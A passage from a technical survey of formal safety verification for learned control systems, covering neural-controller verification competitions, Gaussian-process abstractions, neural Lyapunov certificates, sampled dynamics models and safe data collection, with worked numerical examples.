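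| Double pendulum (4), more robust controller | 0.3 in each | violation, 5.6 s | violation, 1.2 s | – | violation, 0.4 s |
| Airplane (12) | 1.0 in six variables | violation, 6.8 s | violation, 6.1 s | – | violation, 1.9 s |
| Attitude control (6) | 0.01 in each | proof, 5.2 s | proof, 3.2 s | unclear | proof, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor (12) | 0.8 in six variables | proof, 33 s | proof, 3,466 s | – | open |
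| Spacecraft docking (4) | 36 in position, 0.56 in speed | open | – | – | open |
| Robot navigation (4), standard controller | 0.2 in position | proof, 412 s | proof, 135 s | – | open |
| Robot navigation (4), robust controller | 0.2 in position | proof, 2.3 s | proof, 22 s | proof, 33 s | proof, 7.6 s |
| Cart-pole (4) | 0.1 to 0.2 in each | proof for a smaller set, 227 s | open | – | – |

Two tools could now prove the quadrotor safe, whereas most had failed on it in 2023. CORA finished in 33 seconds, while CROWN-Reach had to split the initial set into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. JuliaReach could prove safety only for an initial set one hundredth as wide in each of the six uncertain variables, which has a trillionth of the volume. But CROWN-Reach did better than CORA on the double pendulum, where it split the initial set into 225 pieces and finished the proof in about a minute.

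The short proof times may also depend on small initial sets. In the attitude problem, each of the six variables starts within an interval of width 0.01. Covering a range of 0.1 in every variable would take a million boxes of this size. At three seconds each, checking them one after another on the same machine would take more than a month. A tool may manage with fewer, larger boxes, but the results in the table do not establish this.

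Controllers also differ in how easy they are to verify. The navigation robot has two controllers of the same size, one trained on single states, as usual, and the other on whole sets of states. CORA needed 412 seconds for the first, including repeated splitting, and 2.3 seconds for the second. CROWN-Reach split the initial set into 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second. Retraining the controller, where possible, may therefore save more time than switching to a better tool.

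### The two problems that stayed open

No tool verified the spacecraft docking problem for the full initial set. CORA verified the cart-pole problem, but only for an initial set 40% as wide as intended in each variable, which is less than 3% of the intended volume.

The cart-pole's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, and the requirement covers ten seconds, so the tool has to analyze the network 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this high frequency makes the analysis more conservative. From the eighth second on, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must also all stay within 0.001 of zero, so even a slight overestimate would prevent a proof.

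In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another under a speed limit of $0.2+0.002054\,d$ metres per second, where $d$ is the distance between them in metres. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear requirement, but it can hardly be the only reason, because POLAR-Express, CORA and JuliaReach all verified a docking problem with the same speed limit in the 2023 comparison. That version had a smaller network, an initial set only 2 m wide in each direction, and a fixed initial velocity.

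The large initial set of the 2026 version also leaves almost no margin at the start. At the nearest corner, the spacecraft is 99 m away and may be moving at up to 0.396 m/s, while the limit there is 0.403 m/s. A reachable set that overestimates the speed by 2% in the first second therefore contains forbidden states. When JuliaReach's developers halved the range of initial velocities, the highest initial speed fell to 0.198 m/s and the proof succeeded. CORA's reachable set for the full problem grew out of control while simulated runs stayed stable, so repeatedly passing the set through the network also seems to contribute to the difficulty.

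### The question behind a verdict

immrax found a violation on the single pendulum, where the other three tools found proofs. They do not contradict each other, because immrax analyses a controller that reacts continuously, while the others analyse one that acts every 0.05 seconds and holds its output in between. The pendulum must have fallen below a certain angle within half a second. With continuous feedback it arrives too late from one corner of the initial set. So a proof for one version of the loop says nothing certain about the other. For immrax and the attitude problem, Sasaki and colleagues list a violation in one place and a proof in another, so the result is unclear.

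In the aircraft problem, the pilot may choose among several accelerations after each advisory from the network, and the requirement covers all of these choices. The tools used a different simplification here, a fixed rule under which the pilot always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. This makes the problem much easier, but the three proofs do not cover a pilot who switches between the choices.

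From 2025 to 2026, hardly any verdicts changed. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach's developers rewrote its Taylor-model code and cut the time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Sasaki and colleagues call for richer plants and for larger networks than the present controllers, which have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers.

### Networks without a plant

Verification of networks alone has advanced much further. A typical problem is to prove that an image classifier's output stays the same when every pixel changes slightly. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The competition's networks had up to 138 million parameters.

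Part of the difference is that the tool passes through such a network only once, so slightly loose bounds may still settle the question. In a closed loop, each step starts from the previous step's loose bounds, and the cruise control repeats this 50 times.

Verification tools still have limits even on networks alone. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organizers, ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness questions about six modern image classifiers, with 1,000 seconds for each question. It left 5% unanswered overall and 14% for one of the classifiers. The tools also make mistakes. The organizers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples from NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool, and one from α,β-CROWN. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a right one earns 10, which gives developers a strong incentive to avoid unsound shortcuts. An engineer who relies on a single tool has no such check, but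 running a second tool that works differently gives some protection.

### A plant that nobody had to learn

All 12 plants in the ARCH competition come as equations with exact parameters. Only the unicycle has a disturbance, an error of at most 0.0001 in its acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as an unknown constant, which would suit a fixed model error but does not cover a disturbance that varies during the run. Simulations reach the unicycle's target region only at the last moment, so the proof needed high precision. The larger error of a learned model might well have prevented the proof.

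One VNN-COMP problem comes closer to learned dynamics. A small ReLU network replaces the equations of a quadrotor that moves in two dimensions, and the tool has to prove that a second network stabilizes this model. The proof holds for the quadrotor itself only if it also accounts for a bound on the difference between the model and the quadrotor, such as the one Knuth and colleagues estimate from slopes.

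Such a bound enlarges the reachable set more when the computation is loose. Suppose the plant in the one-variable example is a learned model with an error of up to 0.02 at every step. With exact computation, the half-width of the reachable set halves at each step and then grows by 0.02, so it settles at 0.04. With polynomials of degree 2 it settles at 0.053, and with linear bounds at 0.08. If the tool passes on only the range of the network's output, the set grows without limit, however small the model error is.

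## 2019 to 2026: dividing the state space where the analysis needs detail

To prove the competition's quadrotor safe, CROWN-Reach had to split the set of starting states into 1,024 pieces. Splitting helps almost any analysis, because bounds are usually more accurate on a small region than on a large one. But a uniformly fine division, like the fixed grid of 2017, uses most of its computation on regions where a coarse division would have been enough. It takes less computation to analyse coarsely first and then split only the regions that are still undecided.

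Take a system with one state variable $x$ that must stay between 0 and 1. A GP predicts that the next state is $1.25x$, with an error of at most 0.05. A cell (a small interval of states) is safe for one step if its highest possible next state is at most 1, and unsafe if its lowest is above 1. From the cell between 0 and 0.5, the system can reach at most 0.675, so that cell is safe. From the cell between 0.5 and 1, it can reach anything from 0.575 to 1.3, so that cell is undecided. Halving only the undecided cells gives:

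| Width of the smallest cells | Cells checked so far | Length still undecided |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.500 |
| 1/4 | 4 | 0.250 |
| 1/8 | 6 | 0.125 |
| 1/16 | 8 | 0.125 |
| 1/32 | 12 | 0.094 |
| 1/64 | 18 | 0.094 |
| 1/128 | 30 | 0.086 |

A uniform grid with cells of width 1/128 would need 128 checks instead of 30. But no matter how small the cells are, the undecided length never falls below 0.08. For any state between 0.76 and 0.84, the prediction is within 0.05 of the limit, so the data are consistent with both a safe and an unsafe next state. If more measurements halve the error, the undecided strip shrinks to the states between 0.78 and 0.82.

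The saving is larger with more state variables, because the undecided cells lie along a boundary that has one dimension fewer than the state space. With six variables and 32 cells per axis, a uniform grid has about a billion cells, while a layer one cell thick has about 34 million. The layer's cell count is still large, and it grows exponentially with the number of variables.

### From an error bound to transition probabilities

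An abstraction, a finite model built from such cells, extends the analysis to many steps. Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) built what they believe was the first one for a system with unknown dynamics in *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*. Their abstraction is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP) with one state for each cell and one for everything outside the permitted region. For every control action and every pair of cells, it gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the system moves from the first cell to the second in one step. It needs a range because the probability depends on where in the first cell the system is and on the model's error.

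The limits come from the GP, whose prediction maps a whole cell to a region called the cell's image. Suppose the error in each of $n$ state variables is at most ε with probability at least $1-\delta$. If the image lies inside the target cell with more than ε to spare on every side, the transition probability is at least $(1-\delta)^n$. If the image lies farther than ε from the target, the probability is at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$. With two variables and a δ of 0.01, these limits are 0.98 and 0.02. In every other case, the limits are the trivial 0 and 1.

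The analysis then computes the lowest probability of staying safe for $k$ steps, starting from $p_0=1$ in the permitted cells and $p_0=0$ outside:

$$p_k(q)=\min_{a}\ \min_{\gamma}\ \sum_{q'}\gamma(q')\,p_{k-1}(q').$$

Here $a$ is the control action, and γ is any set of transition probabilities that respects the limits and sums to 1. As in HJ reachability, an imaginary opponent chooses the worst γ. Jackson and colleagues also minimize over the actions so that the guarantee holds whatever the controller does.

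For example, a cell might have three possible successors:

| Successor | Probability of staying safe from there | Limits on the transition |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the permitted region | 0 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Cell A | 0.5 | 0.20 to 0.50 |
| Cell B | 1 | 0.40 to 0.70 |

The opponent gives the worst successors as much probability as the limits allow, so the three probabilities are 0.10, 0.50 and 0.40, and the probability of staying safe is 0.65. With the most favourable probabilities (0.02, 0.28 and 0.70), it is 0.84. The true value lies between the two.

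A small gap between the lower and upper bounds on a one-step probability grows over many steps. If every permitted cell has a probability between 0.90 and 0.98 of staying safe for one more step, the probability of staying safe for ten steps lies between $0.90^{10}\approx 0.35$ and $0.98^{10}\approx 0.82$. If smaller cells narrow the one-step interval to between 0.94 and 0.96, the ten-step interval narrows to between 0.54 and 0.66. The refined analysis then proves that the system meets a requirement of at least 0.5, for which the coarse analysis was inconclusive. It also proves that the system fails a requirement of 0.7, but an engineer who requires 0.6 has to refine further.

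Multiplying the probabilities in this way can itself make the analysis more conservative. The system in the 2020 paper has no random disturbances, so its transition probabilities reflect only uncertainty about the model. A uniform error bound with a δ of 0.01 holds for all ten steps at once with 99% probability. The finite model applies the same 1% chance of error separately at every step, which lowers the guarantee to about 90%. Choosing a much smaller δ largely avoids this loss, because β grows very slowly as δ shrinks.

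Multiplying probabilities across steps is appropriate for disturbances, such as gusts, that are independent at each step. *Strategy Synthesis for Partially-known Switched Stochastic Systems* (Jackson, Frew and colleagues, 2021) adds such disturbances to the analysis by widening the margin from ε to ε + η, where η covers the disturbance with high probability. It then selects the actions that maximize the guaranteed probability of success. A second computation, which selects the actions and resolves the uncertainty in favour of success, gives an upper limit on the probability any controller could achieve. The difference between the two probabilities shows how much the cautious controller's chance of success might be below the best achievable.

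### Cells, measurements and computing time

In the 2020 experiments, the permitted region was a square 8 units wide, divided into 1,024 cells with sides of 0.25. The GPs learned from 1,000 measurements. With an ε of 0.12, a target cell shrank by 0.12 on each side, leaving a core only 0.01 wide, so the analysis could almost never prove which cell the system would enter. It could still rule out distant cells, and it separately bounded the probability of leaving the whole square.

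A smaller ε made the results worse because the probability that the error stayed within it became too low. As ε shrank further, the guaranteed probability of safety fell to zero almost everywhere. For one nonlinear system that slowly spirals outward, most of the square was certain to be safe for one step, but only cells around the centre were certain to be safe for six. Some cells had a minimum probability of 0 and a maximum of 1, which excludes no possible value.

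Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022), in *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, separated the uncertainty due to missing data from the uncertainty due to cell size. They analysed a linear system twice on the same grid, once with the true equations and once with a learned model. Even with the true equations, some cells stayed undecided. With 100 measurements, the model error left many more undecided. With 500 and 2,000 measurements, the result approached that of the true equations, but more and more slowly. Improving on the true-equation result would require smaller cells.

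They also stopped using one ε for all transitions. For each pair of cells, they chose the largest ε that did not change whether the image was clearly inside or clearly outside the target, because a larger ε covers more of the possible model error. This choice gave the narrowest probability intervals at every grid size they tried.

With 200 measurements, the whole analysis took 16 seconds for 65 states, about six minutes for 1,025 and just over eight minutes for 1,601. Bounding the GP's prediction and standard deviation over each cell took almost all of that time. The final step, computing the safety probabilities, took less than a quarter of a second even in the largest case.

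A nonlinear system with 16,384 cells and 2,000 measurements took 91.2 hours, or about 20 seconds per cell, compared with 0.3 seconds in the smaller tests. The additional measurements are probably the main reason, because the work per cell grows with the square of the number of measurements. Jackson and colleagues bound the GP over a cell by splitting the cell a fixed number of times. They note that with more data, the bound after the same number of splits can become looser because it adds up more terms. An engineer who collects more measurements may therefore need a longer computation to benefit from them.

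All these grids were uniform, and all the systems had two state variables. Jackson and colleagues suggested using the undecided cells to choose where to refine the grid or collect more data, but they did not test this.

The 2022 paper also gives a formula for the limit $B$ on the RKHS norm, which would remove one of the hardest assumptions, but the formula is wrong in general and can give a value that is far too small. It divides the function's largest absolute value by the square root of the smallest kernel value between any two points of the region. For a function that goes from +1 to −1 between two inputs with a kernel value of 0.98, it gives 1.01, although the norm is at least 10. The abstraction is still sound if the engineer gets a valid $B$ another way.

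### Keeping track of where each disturbance leads

An IMDP can be very conservative even with a perfect model, because it bounds the probability of reaching each cell separately and so loses information about groups of cells. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example with six cells in a row. It divides the possible disturbances into five ranges, each with probability 1/5. A disturbance in the first range takes the system to cell 1 or 2, one in the second range to cell 2 or 3, and so on up to cell 5 or 6.

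No disturbance range always leads to the same cell, so every lower limit in the IMDP is zero. The upper limits are 1/5 for the two end cells and 2/5 for the others. The opponent can therefore put all the probability on cells 1, 2 and 3. This is impossible in the real system, because a disturbance in the last range always leads to cell 5 or 6.

Gracia and Lahijanian replace the intervals with a set-valued model. It keeps the five groups of cells with their exact probabilities and lets the opponent choose only the cell within each group. The worst-case value is then

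$$\sum_{c}P(c)\,\min_{q'\in Q_c}p_{k-1}(q'),$$

where $P(c)$ is the probability of disturbance range $c$ and $Q_c$ is the group of cells it can lead to. Suppose that the probabilities of staying safe from the six cells are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The IMDP gives an interval from 0.24 to 0.76, and the set-valued model gives 0.40 to 0.60, with the same cells.

They prove that their model is never looser than an IMDP on the same division of states and disturbances. In the following table, the gap is the average difference between the upper and lower bounds on the probability of success, and the time covers building the model and computing the controller or the probabilities.

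| System | States in the model | Disturbance ranges | Gap: IMDP | Gap: set-valued | Time: IMDP | Time: set-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, 2 variables | 901 | 145 | 0.156 | 0.083 | 0.9 min | 0.8 min |
| Unicycle, 2 variables | 5,626 | 145 | 0.048 | 0.020 | 19 min | 5 min |
| Unicycle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 37 | 0.885 | 0.558 | 7 min | 12 min |
| Unicycle, 3 variables | 27,001 | 101 | 0.497 | 0.260 | 13 min | 28 min |
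| Temperature in 2 rooms | 145 | 17 | 0.031 | 0.013 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| Temperature in 3 rooms | 1,729 | 65 | 0.066 | 0.015 | 2 s | 7 s |
| Temperature in 4 rooms | 20,737 | 257 | 0.150 | 0.021 | 2 min | 7 min |

Most of the gap came from excess caution. For the unicycle with 901 states, the guaranteed success probability, averaged over 100 sampled starting cells, was 0.645 with the IMDP and 0.923 with the set-valued model, while more than 99% of simulated runs succeeded. For the three-variable unicycle, dividing the disturbances more finely can halve the gap without adding cells. Gracia and Lahijanian also tried an IMDP with additional limits for groups of cells. It was almost as tight for the two-variable unicycle, but it exceeded the six-hour time limit in the last three-variable case.

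In the room example, computing time rises steeply with dimension. Each room has 12 temperature cells, so adding a room multiplies the number of cells by 12. It also multiplies the number of disturbance ranges by about four. The computing time of the set-valued model rose about 45-fold from two rooms to three and almost 70-fold from three to four. If each further room multiplied the time by 60, six rooms would take more than two weeks.

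Gracia and Lahijanian assume known dynamics and a known distribution of disturbances. Their proofs require only a set guaranteed to contain the reachable states, so an engineer with a learned model could enlarge each set by the GP's error bound. The gap would then no longer shrink to zero as the cells get smaller.

### Training a certificate against counterexamples

A certificate replaces the results an abstraction stores for every cell with a single function of the state. One kind is the Lyapunov function $W$ of the 2017 method, which falls at every step and so proves that the system converges to its goal. A barrier certificate proves safety without requiring the system to converge. It is a function $h$ that is negative in every forbidden state and, if it is at least zero at one step, is also at least zero at the next. For the car with brakes that deliver at least 5 m/s², the margin $h=z-v^2/10$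 is a barrier certificate under full braking.

Such a function is hard to find. *Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) uses a neural network for $W$ and trains it together with the controller. A learner adjusts both functions by gradient descent to reduce violations of the Lyapunov conditions at a collection of states. A falsifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. If it finds one, that state is added to the collection and the learner continues. If no such state exists, the controlled system is provably stable.

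A small example shows how the loop works. A system with two state variables follows

$$x_1^+=0.5x_1+x_2,\qquad x_2^+=0.5x_2,$$

and the learner may choose the number $c$ in $W=x_1^2+c\,x_2^2$. It starts with $c=1$. The falsifier finds the state (0, 1), from which the system moves to (1, 0.5) and $W$ rises from 1 to 1.25. To make $W$ fall there, $c$ has to exceed 4/3, so the learner tries 1.5. The falsifier now finds (2/3, 1), where $W$ rises from 1.94 to 2.15. This state requires a $c$ above 16/9, and the learner tries 2. No counterexample is left, and $W=x_1^2+2x_2^2$ proves that the system converges from every state.

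A network has thousands of adjustable numbers instead of one, and its falsifier needs a solver to search for counterexamples. The *Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) explains that Chang and colleagues use dReal, which solves formulas over real numbers and can handle the exponential functions in their networks. If dReal reports that no counterexample exists, that is a proof, but a counterexample it reports may be a state that meets the condition and only comes within a small numerical tolerance of violating it. Such false alarms are likely near the goal, where even a valid $W$ barely decreases, so such methods usually have to exclude a small region there.

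The survey reports that the certified region of attraction was in some cases 600% larger than the one guaranteed for a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller designed from a linear approximation. The usual certificate for such a controller is a quadratic function, whose level sets are ellipses. A network's level sets can follow the true region more closely. But the 600% figure compares only the guaranteed regions, and the standard controller may well have worked in a much larger region than anyone had proved.

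Some later methods are designed to enlarge the region. *PolarNet*, a 2026 paper on network architectures for Lyapunov functions, describes methods that repeatedly estimate the current region of attraction during training and collect training states in and just around it. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) starts from a deliberately small certified region and expands it while training the controller. For an inverted pendulum, this took longer than training without expansion but gave a significantly larger region. The final certified region still left out some randomly chosen starting states that the controller stabilized.

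### Proving that no counterexample exists

An exact solver is slow for large networks, so many methods search for counterexamples by sampling or gradient ascent. This speeds up training, but failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026), for instance, trains controllers and Lyapunov functions that depend on a varying parameter as well as the state. Its first stage ends when fewer than 1% of the tested points violate the condition and the store of counterexamples has not grown for 100 iterations. The result is a good candidate for a certificate, but it becomes a proof only if a verifier rules out violations everywhere in the region.

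Branch and bound divides the state space where the analysis needs detail. The verifier computes a lower bound on the decrease in $W$ over a whole box of states. If the bound is positive, the box is verified. Otherwise, the verifier splits the box and computes a bound for each part.

In the one-variable system from the 2017 example, the next state is $0.9x$. With $W=x^2$, a verifier that bounds the present and next values of $W$ separately gets a lower bound of $a^2-0.81b^2$ on the decrease over a box from $a$ to $b$. For states from 0.1 to 1, repeatedly halving the boxes that fail the check gives 32 boxes after 63 checks. The boxes near 1 are eight times as wide as those near 0.1. A uniform division into boxes as small as those near 0.1 would need 128, and the fixed grid with its global Lipschitz constants needed about 1,000 points for the same range. Most of the reduction therefore comes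 from bounds that adapt to each box, and a factor of four comes from the uneven splitting. A bound that also used the fact that $x$ and $0.9x$ rise together would need no splitting.

Neural network verifiers compute such bounds by linear bound propagation. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (2024) uses these verifiers to certify controllers that receive only sensor readings instead of the full state. Earlier work on neural Lyapunov functions mostly avoided this problem because its verification methods did not scale well enough. A controller with incomplete readings has to estimate the missing variables, and the certificate must also cover the estimation errors. For a pendulum with two state variables, the proof then has to cover four variables, so dividing each axis into ten intervals produces 10,000 boxes instead of 100.

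A network can also satisfy the Lyapunov conditions everywhere and still be hard to verify, because the computed bounds on it are loose. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) therefore uses the verifier's bounds during training. Its training procedure reduces the computed worst-case violation over each box, instead of the violation at single states, and splits boxes that remain difficult. This favours networks with tight bounds, so the final verification should need fewer splits, but each training step requires more computation.

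These certificates hold for the equations given to the verifier. If those equations are a learned model, the proof must subtract an allowance for the model's error from the decrease. In the 2017 example, an allowance of 0.04 ruled out a proof wherever $|x|$ was below 0.46. Branch and bound would keep splitting that region forever, and a better $W$ would help only if it fell faster there relative to the allowance. A practical verifier therefore needs a smallest box size. The engineer can then decide where to measure by looking at the boxes that are still undecided at that size despite nearly exact bounds.

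### When the search fails

In the two-variable example, $W=x_1^2+x_2^2$ failed even though the system converges to zero from every state. The counterexample (0, 1) showed only that $W$ is not a certificate. From (0, 1), the system moves to (1, 0.5), then (1, 0.25), then (0.75, 0.125), and continues towards zero.

A search can fail because the permitted family of functions contains no valid certificate, or because gradient descent misses a valid one. Jackson and colleagues object to barrier functions for learned systems because the designer is not guaranteed to find one even if it exists. The verifier may also run out of time on a valid certificate because its bounds are too loose. To show that the system is unsafe, the engineer needs an actual run that reaches a forbidden state, or a proof that such a run exists.

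An abstraction can sometimes prove that a system fails a safety requirement, because it computes an upper limit on the probability of staying safe as well as a lower one. If the upper limit for a cell is 0.66 and the requirement is 0.7, no starting state in that cell meets the requirement, provided that the model's error bound holds. An unsuccessful certificate search gives no such upper limit, so the engineer cannot tell whether to train a larger network, buy more computing time, collect more data or redesign the controller.

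## 2020 to 2026: sampled dynamics models and safe data collection

When an analysis is inconclusive, the engineer can make the computation less conservative or collect more data. The methods described so far compute how a whole set of states evolves and usually allow for the worst model error at every step. Since 2020, researchers have also sampled many complete models that fit the data, simulated each one, and accepted a plan only if it stays safe in all of them. Others have worked out how a machine can collect the data it lacks while provably staying safe.

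### Simulating whole models

In the earlier example $x_{k+1}=-x_k+g$, treating the constant error $g$ as if it could change at every step raised the bound on the state after fifty steps from 0.02 to 1. A simulation avoids this increase because it draws one value of $g$ and keeps it for the whole run.

With a GP, each simulation has to draw a whole function instead of a number. It can't store the function's values at infinitely many points, so it draws them only at the states and inputs it visits. It draws the first value from the GP's prediction, adds this value to the data as if it were an exact measurement, and draws the next value from the updated GP. The model error is therefore the same whenever the simulated system returns to the same state and input.

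A finite number of samples can miss the true function. Suppose the car's brakes deliver a constant deceleration somewhere between 5 and 11 m/s², and the engineer simulates ten cars with values drawn uniformly at random from this range. On average, the weakest brakes among the ten deliver about 5.5 m/s², so all ten cars might stop from 20 m/s within 36 m. If the real brakes deliver 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m.

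Lew and Pavone proved in 2020 that this problem disappears in the limit. They simulate sampled models and enclose the resulting states in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. As the number of samples grows, this set converges to the convex hull of the true reachable set. They speed up convergence by searching for samples that push the set outward. But the theorem gives no finite number of samples that guarantees the set is large enough, so an analysis based on finitely many samples may miss reachable states and be unsound.

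A safety margin can close this gap. If at least one sampled car brakes within 0.1 m/s² of the real one, a plan is safe if it still works after the engineer lowers every sampled deceleration by 0.1. In the worst case, the real value is 5 and a sample has to fall between 5 and 5.1. Each draw has a 1 in 60 chance of doing so, so she needs 274 samples for a 99% chance of getting one. If the car had three such unknown constants and one sample had to be close in all of them, she would need about a million samples.

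### How many functions a proof needs

Prajapat and colleagues extended this argument to functions in their 2025 paper on finite-sample reachability. They ask how many GP samples are needed for at least one to lie within ε of the true function at every input. They treat the true function as fixed, with an RKHS norm of at most $B$, rather than as a random draw from the GP. The samples have no finite RKHS norm, but a rough function can still stay within ε of a smooth one.

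The probability that a single sample is close enough is at least $e^{-(C+\phi(\varepsilon))}$. The term $\phi(\varepsilon)$ comes from a simpler event: a function drawn from the GP before any data stays within ε of zero everywhere with probability $e^{-\phi(\varepsilon)}$. The constant $C$ accounts for the distance between the true function and the GP's prediction. Before any data it is $B^2/2$, and afterwards the engineer can compute it from the measurements. If $p$ is the resulting probability for one sample, all $N$ samples miss with probability at most $(1-p)^N$. To keep this below δ, she needs

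$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-p)} .$$

(When $C$ depends on noisy data, half of δ has to cover the chance that $C$ is too low.)

Suppose that one function in a hundred stays within ε of zero, so $e^{-\phi(\varepsilon)}$ is 0.01, and that δ is also 0.01. Before any measurements, the required number of samples is:

| Norm limit $B$ | One unknown function | Two unknown functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 125,000 |
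| 2 | 3,400 | 2.5 million |
| 3 | 41,000 | 370 million |
| 5 | 124 million | $3\times10^{15}$ |

The count is much larger for two functions because the same sample has to be close in both. A smaller ε also requires many more samples. For the squared-exponential kernel with $d$ inputs, Prajapat and colleagues use the upper bound $\phi(\varepsilon)\le c\,(\ln(1/\varepsilon))^{1+d}$. With $d=2$ and $c=1$, halving ε from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the resulting bound on the sample count by a factor of more than two million.

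The analysis still has to allow for the remaining error ε and for random disturbances of at most $\bar w$. It simulates every sampled model and draws a ball around each predicted state, with a radius of

$$(\varepsilon+\bar w)\,(1+L+L^2+\dots+L^{k-1})$$

after $k$ steps, times a factor for how strongly the unknown part acts on the state. This is the same recursion as for a new worst-case error at every step, but it now applies only to the remainder. With $L=1.2$ and a one-step error of 0.1, the older method's half-width was 0.744 after five steps. If one sample is within 0.002 of the truth and there are no disturbances, the balls have a radius of only 0.015. The sampled trajectories may still be far apart, but that spread reflects real uncertainty about the model.

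### From 70 samples to 20 million

In the lane-change simulation where SafeMPC's ellipsoids failed, Prajapat and colleagues used 200, 20,000 and 20 million samples and computed the ε that each number could guarantee with 99% confidence. More samples gave a smaller ε, and so smaller balls and a tighter reachable set, but beyond a certain number ε hardly changed. The set fitted inside the track only with enough samples. They had optimized the steering commands beforehand with the car's true equations, so the simulation tested the prediction, not a controller that has to choose the commands itself.

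They tested a complete controller on a simulated pendulum, where the GP started with 36 measurements. With ε at 0.002 and disturbances of at most 0.0001, 70 samples were enough for a 99.9% guarantee. This requires each sample to have about a one in ten chance of lying within 0.002 of the true function, which is plausible only because the measurements had already left little uncertainty. They estimated the small-ball probability $e^{-\phi(\varepsilon)}$ by counting samples that stayed close to the GP's prediction, instead of deriving it from the kernel, so the 99.9% guarantee is only as reliable as that estimate.

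The controller plans one sequence of inputs that has to work for all the remaining samples, and it discards samples as it learns more. If the real car slows from 20 to 19.2 m/s in a tenth of a second, a sample that predicted 19.1 m/s models the brakes incorrectly. After each step, the controller simulates every sample again from the measured state and drops those whose new prediction differs from the old one by more than is possible for the ε-close sample. This rule never drops the ε-close sample. It also ensures that the rest of the old plan, extended by one input that keeps the system in its final safe region, still works for all the remaining samples. The controller can therefore always find a new plan, which SafeMPC could not guarantee.

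The controller brought the simulated pendulum upright without breaking a constraint. But each planning step took about 105 milliseconds on a server processor with a powerful graphics card, and the pendulum needed a new input every 15 milliseconds. The controller would have been about seven times too slow for a real pendulum of this kind.

### Thirty samples and five

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used the same counting argument for an algorithm that improves its policy from one episode to the next. The algorithm draws its samples before it has any data and later clips them to the GP's error bounds. It runs a policy only if the policy meets the safety limit, with a margin, in every sampled model.

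Their guarantee is weaker than the 2025 controller's. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the expected total penalty for violations stays within a set limit in every episode. If the limit is 1, a policy with no penalty in 99 out of 100 runs and a penalty of 100 in the other still satisfies the guarantee, because its average penalty is 1.

The theorem also needs very close samples. The safety margin is

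$$\zeta\sqrt{d_x}\,\frac{T^2C_{\max}}{\sigma_w},$$

where ζ is the largest error of the closest sample, $d_x$ the number of state variables, $T$ the number of steps in an episode, $C_{\max}$ the highest cost per step and $\sigma_w$ the noise level. With one state variable, 100 steps, a highest cost of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, the margin is $100{,}000\,\zeta$. To give up no more than 1 unit of the budget, the engineer would need a sample within 0.00001 of the truth everywhere. Lower noise makes the margin larger, because the proof relies on noise to blur the difference between the sampled model and the real system.

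Vignola and colleagues call the required number of samples a conservative worst-case bound and report that far fewer were enough in practice. They used 30 samples in their GP experiments, to match the amount of computation in a competing method, and five with neural networks. In the main GP experiments, they also drew a new random error at every step, which was faster but isn't covered by their theory. In a separate comparison with five random seeds, this shortcut and the theoretically correct version both stayed within the limit on a pendulum and a cart-pole. A third version, which drew new functions after each episode, slightly exceeded the limit on the cart-pole.

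Checking safety in even a few sampled models worked much better than checking it only in the average model, which led the algorithm to break the limit on both tasks. On a real remote-controlled race car, the version with five networks improved on its starting policy and stayed within its limit in three training runs, while a version that used only the average did worse on collisions. Vignola and colleagues present the five-network version as a heuristic without a guarantee.

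### What must be safe and what might be

Sampling makes the computation less conservative, but only data can rule out models. A car whose braking deceleration could be anywhere from 5 to 11 m/s² needs 40 m to stop from 20 m/s in the worst case and 18.2 m in the best. The pessimistic set contains the gaps from which the car is certain to stop in time, 40 m or more. The optimistic set contains the gaps from which it might, 18.2 m or more. Braking hard at a gap of 40 m is therefore a safe test, however strong the brakes are within that range. If the driver measures 8 m/s² with an accuracy of 0.5, the two limits move to 26.7 and 23.5 m. A useful test is certain to be safe and could shrink the difference between the two sets.

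SafeOpt, the 2015 algorithm for tuning a machine by trial, turned this idea into a procedure. It looks among the settings that are certain to be safe for those that might be the best and those that might, if measured, prove more settings safe. It then tries the one whose outcome is most uncertain. With high probability it never tries an unsafe setting, and after finitely many trials it finds a nearly optimal one among those it can reach through a chain of safe trials.

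For example, suppose a car's spare grip in a bend is 5 m/s² at 10 m/s and falls by 0.4 m/s² for every additional m/s, so the car slides above 22.5 m/s. The engineer knows only that spare grip changes by at most 1 m/s² per m/s. After an exact test at 10 m/s, she can certify speeds up to 15 m/s. At 15 m/s she measures a spare grip of 3 m/s² and can certify speeds up to 18 m/s, and a test at 18 m/s lets her certify up to 19.8 m/s. Each test covers 40% of the remaining gap to 22.5 m/s. If she could prove that spare grip changes by at most 0.4 m/s² per m/s, she could certify the whole safe range after the first test. If she could prove only a bound of 2, each test would cover just 20% of the remaining gap.

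Noise can stop the process early. If the sensor may be wrong by 0.2 and reads 0.2 too low every time, she can't certify any speed above 21.5 m/s.

### A case with exact safe sets

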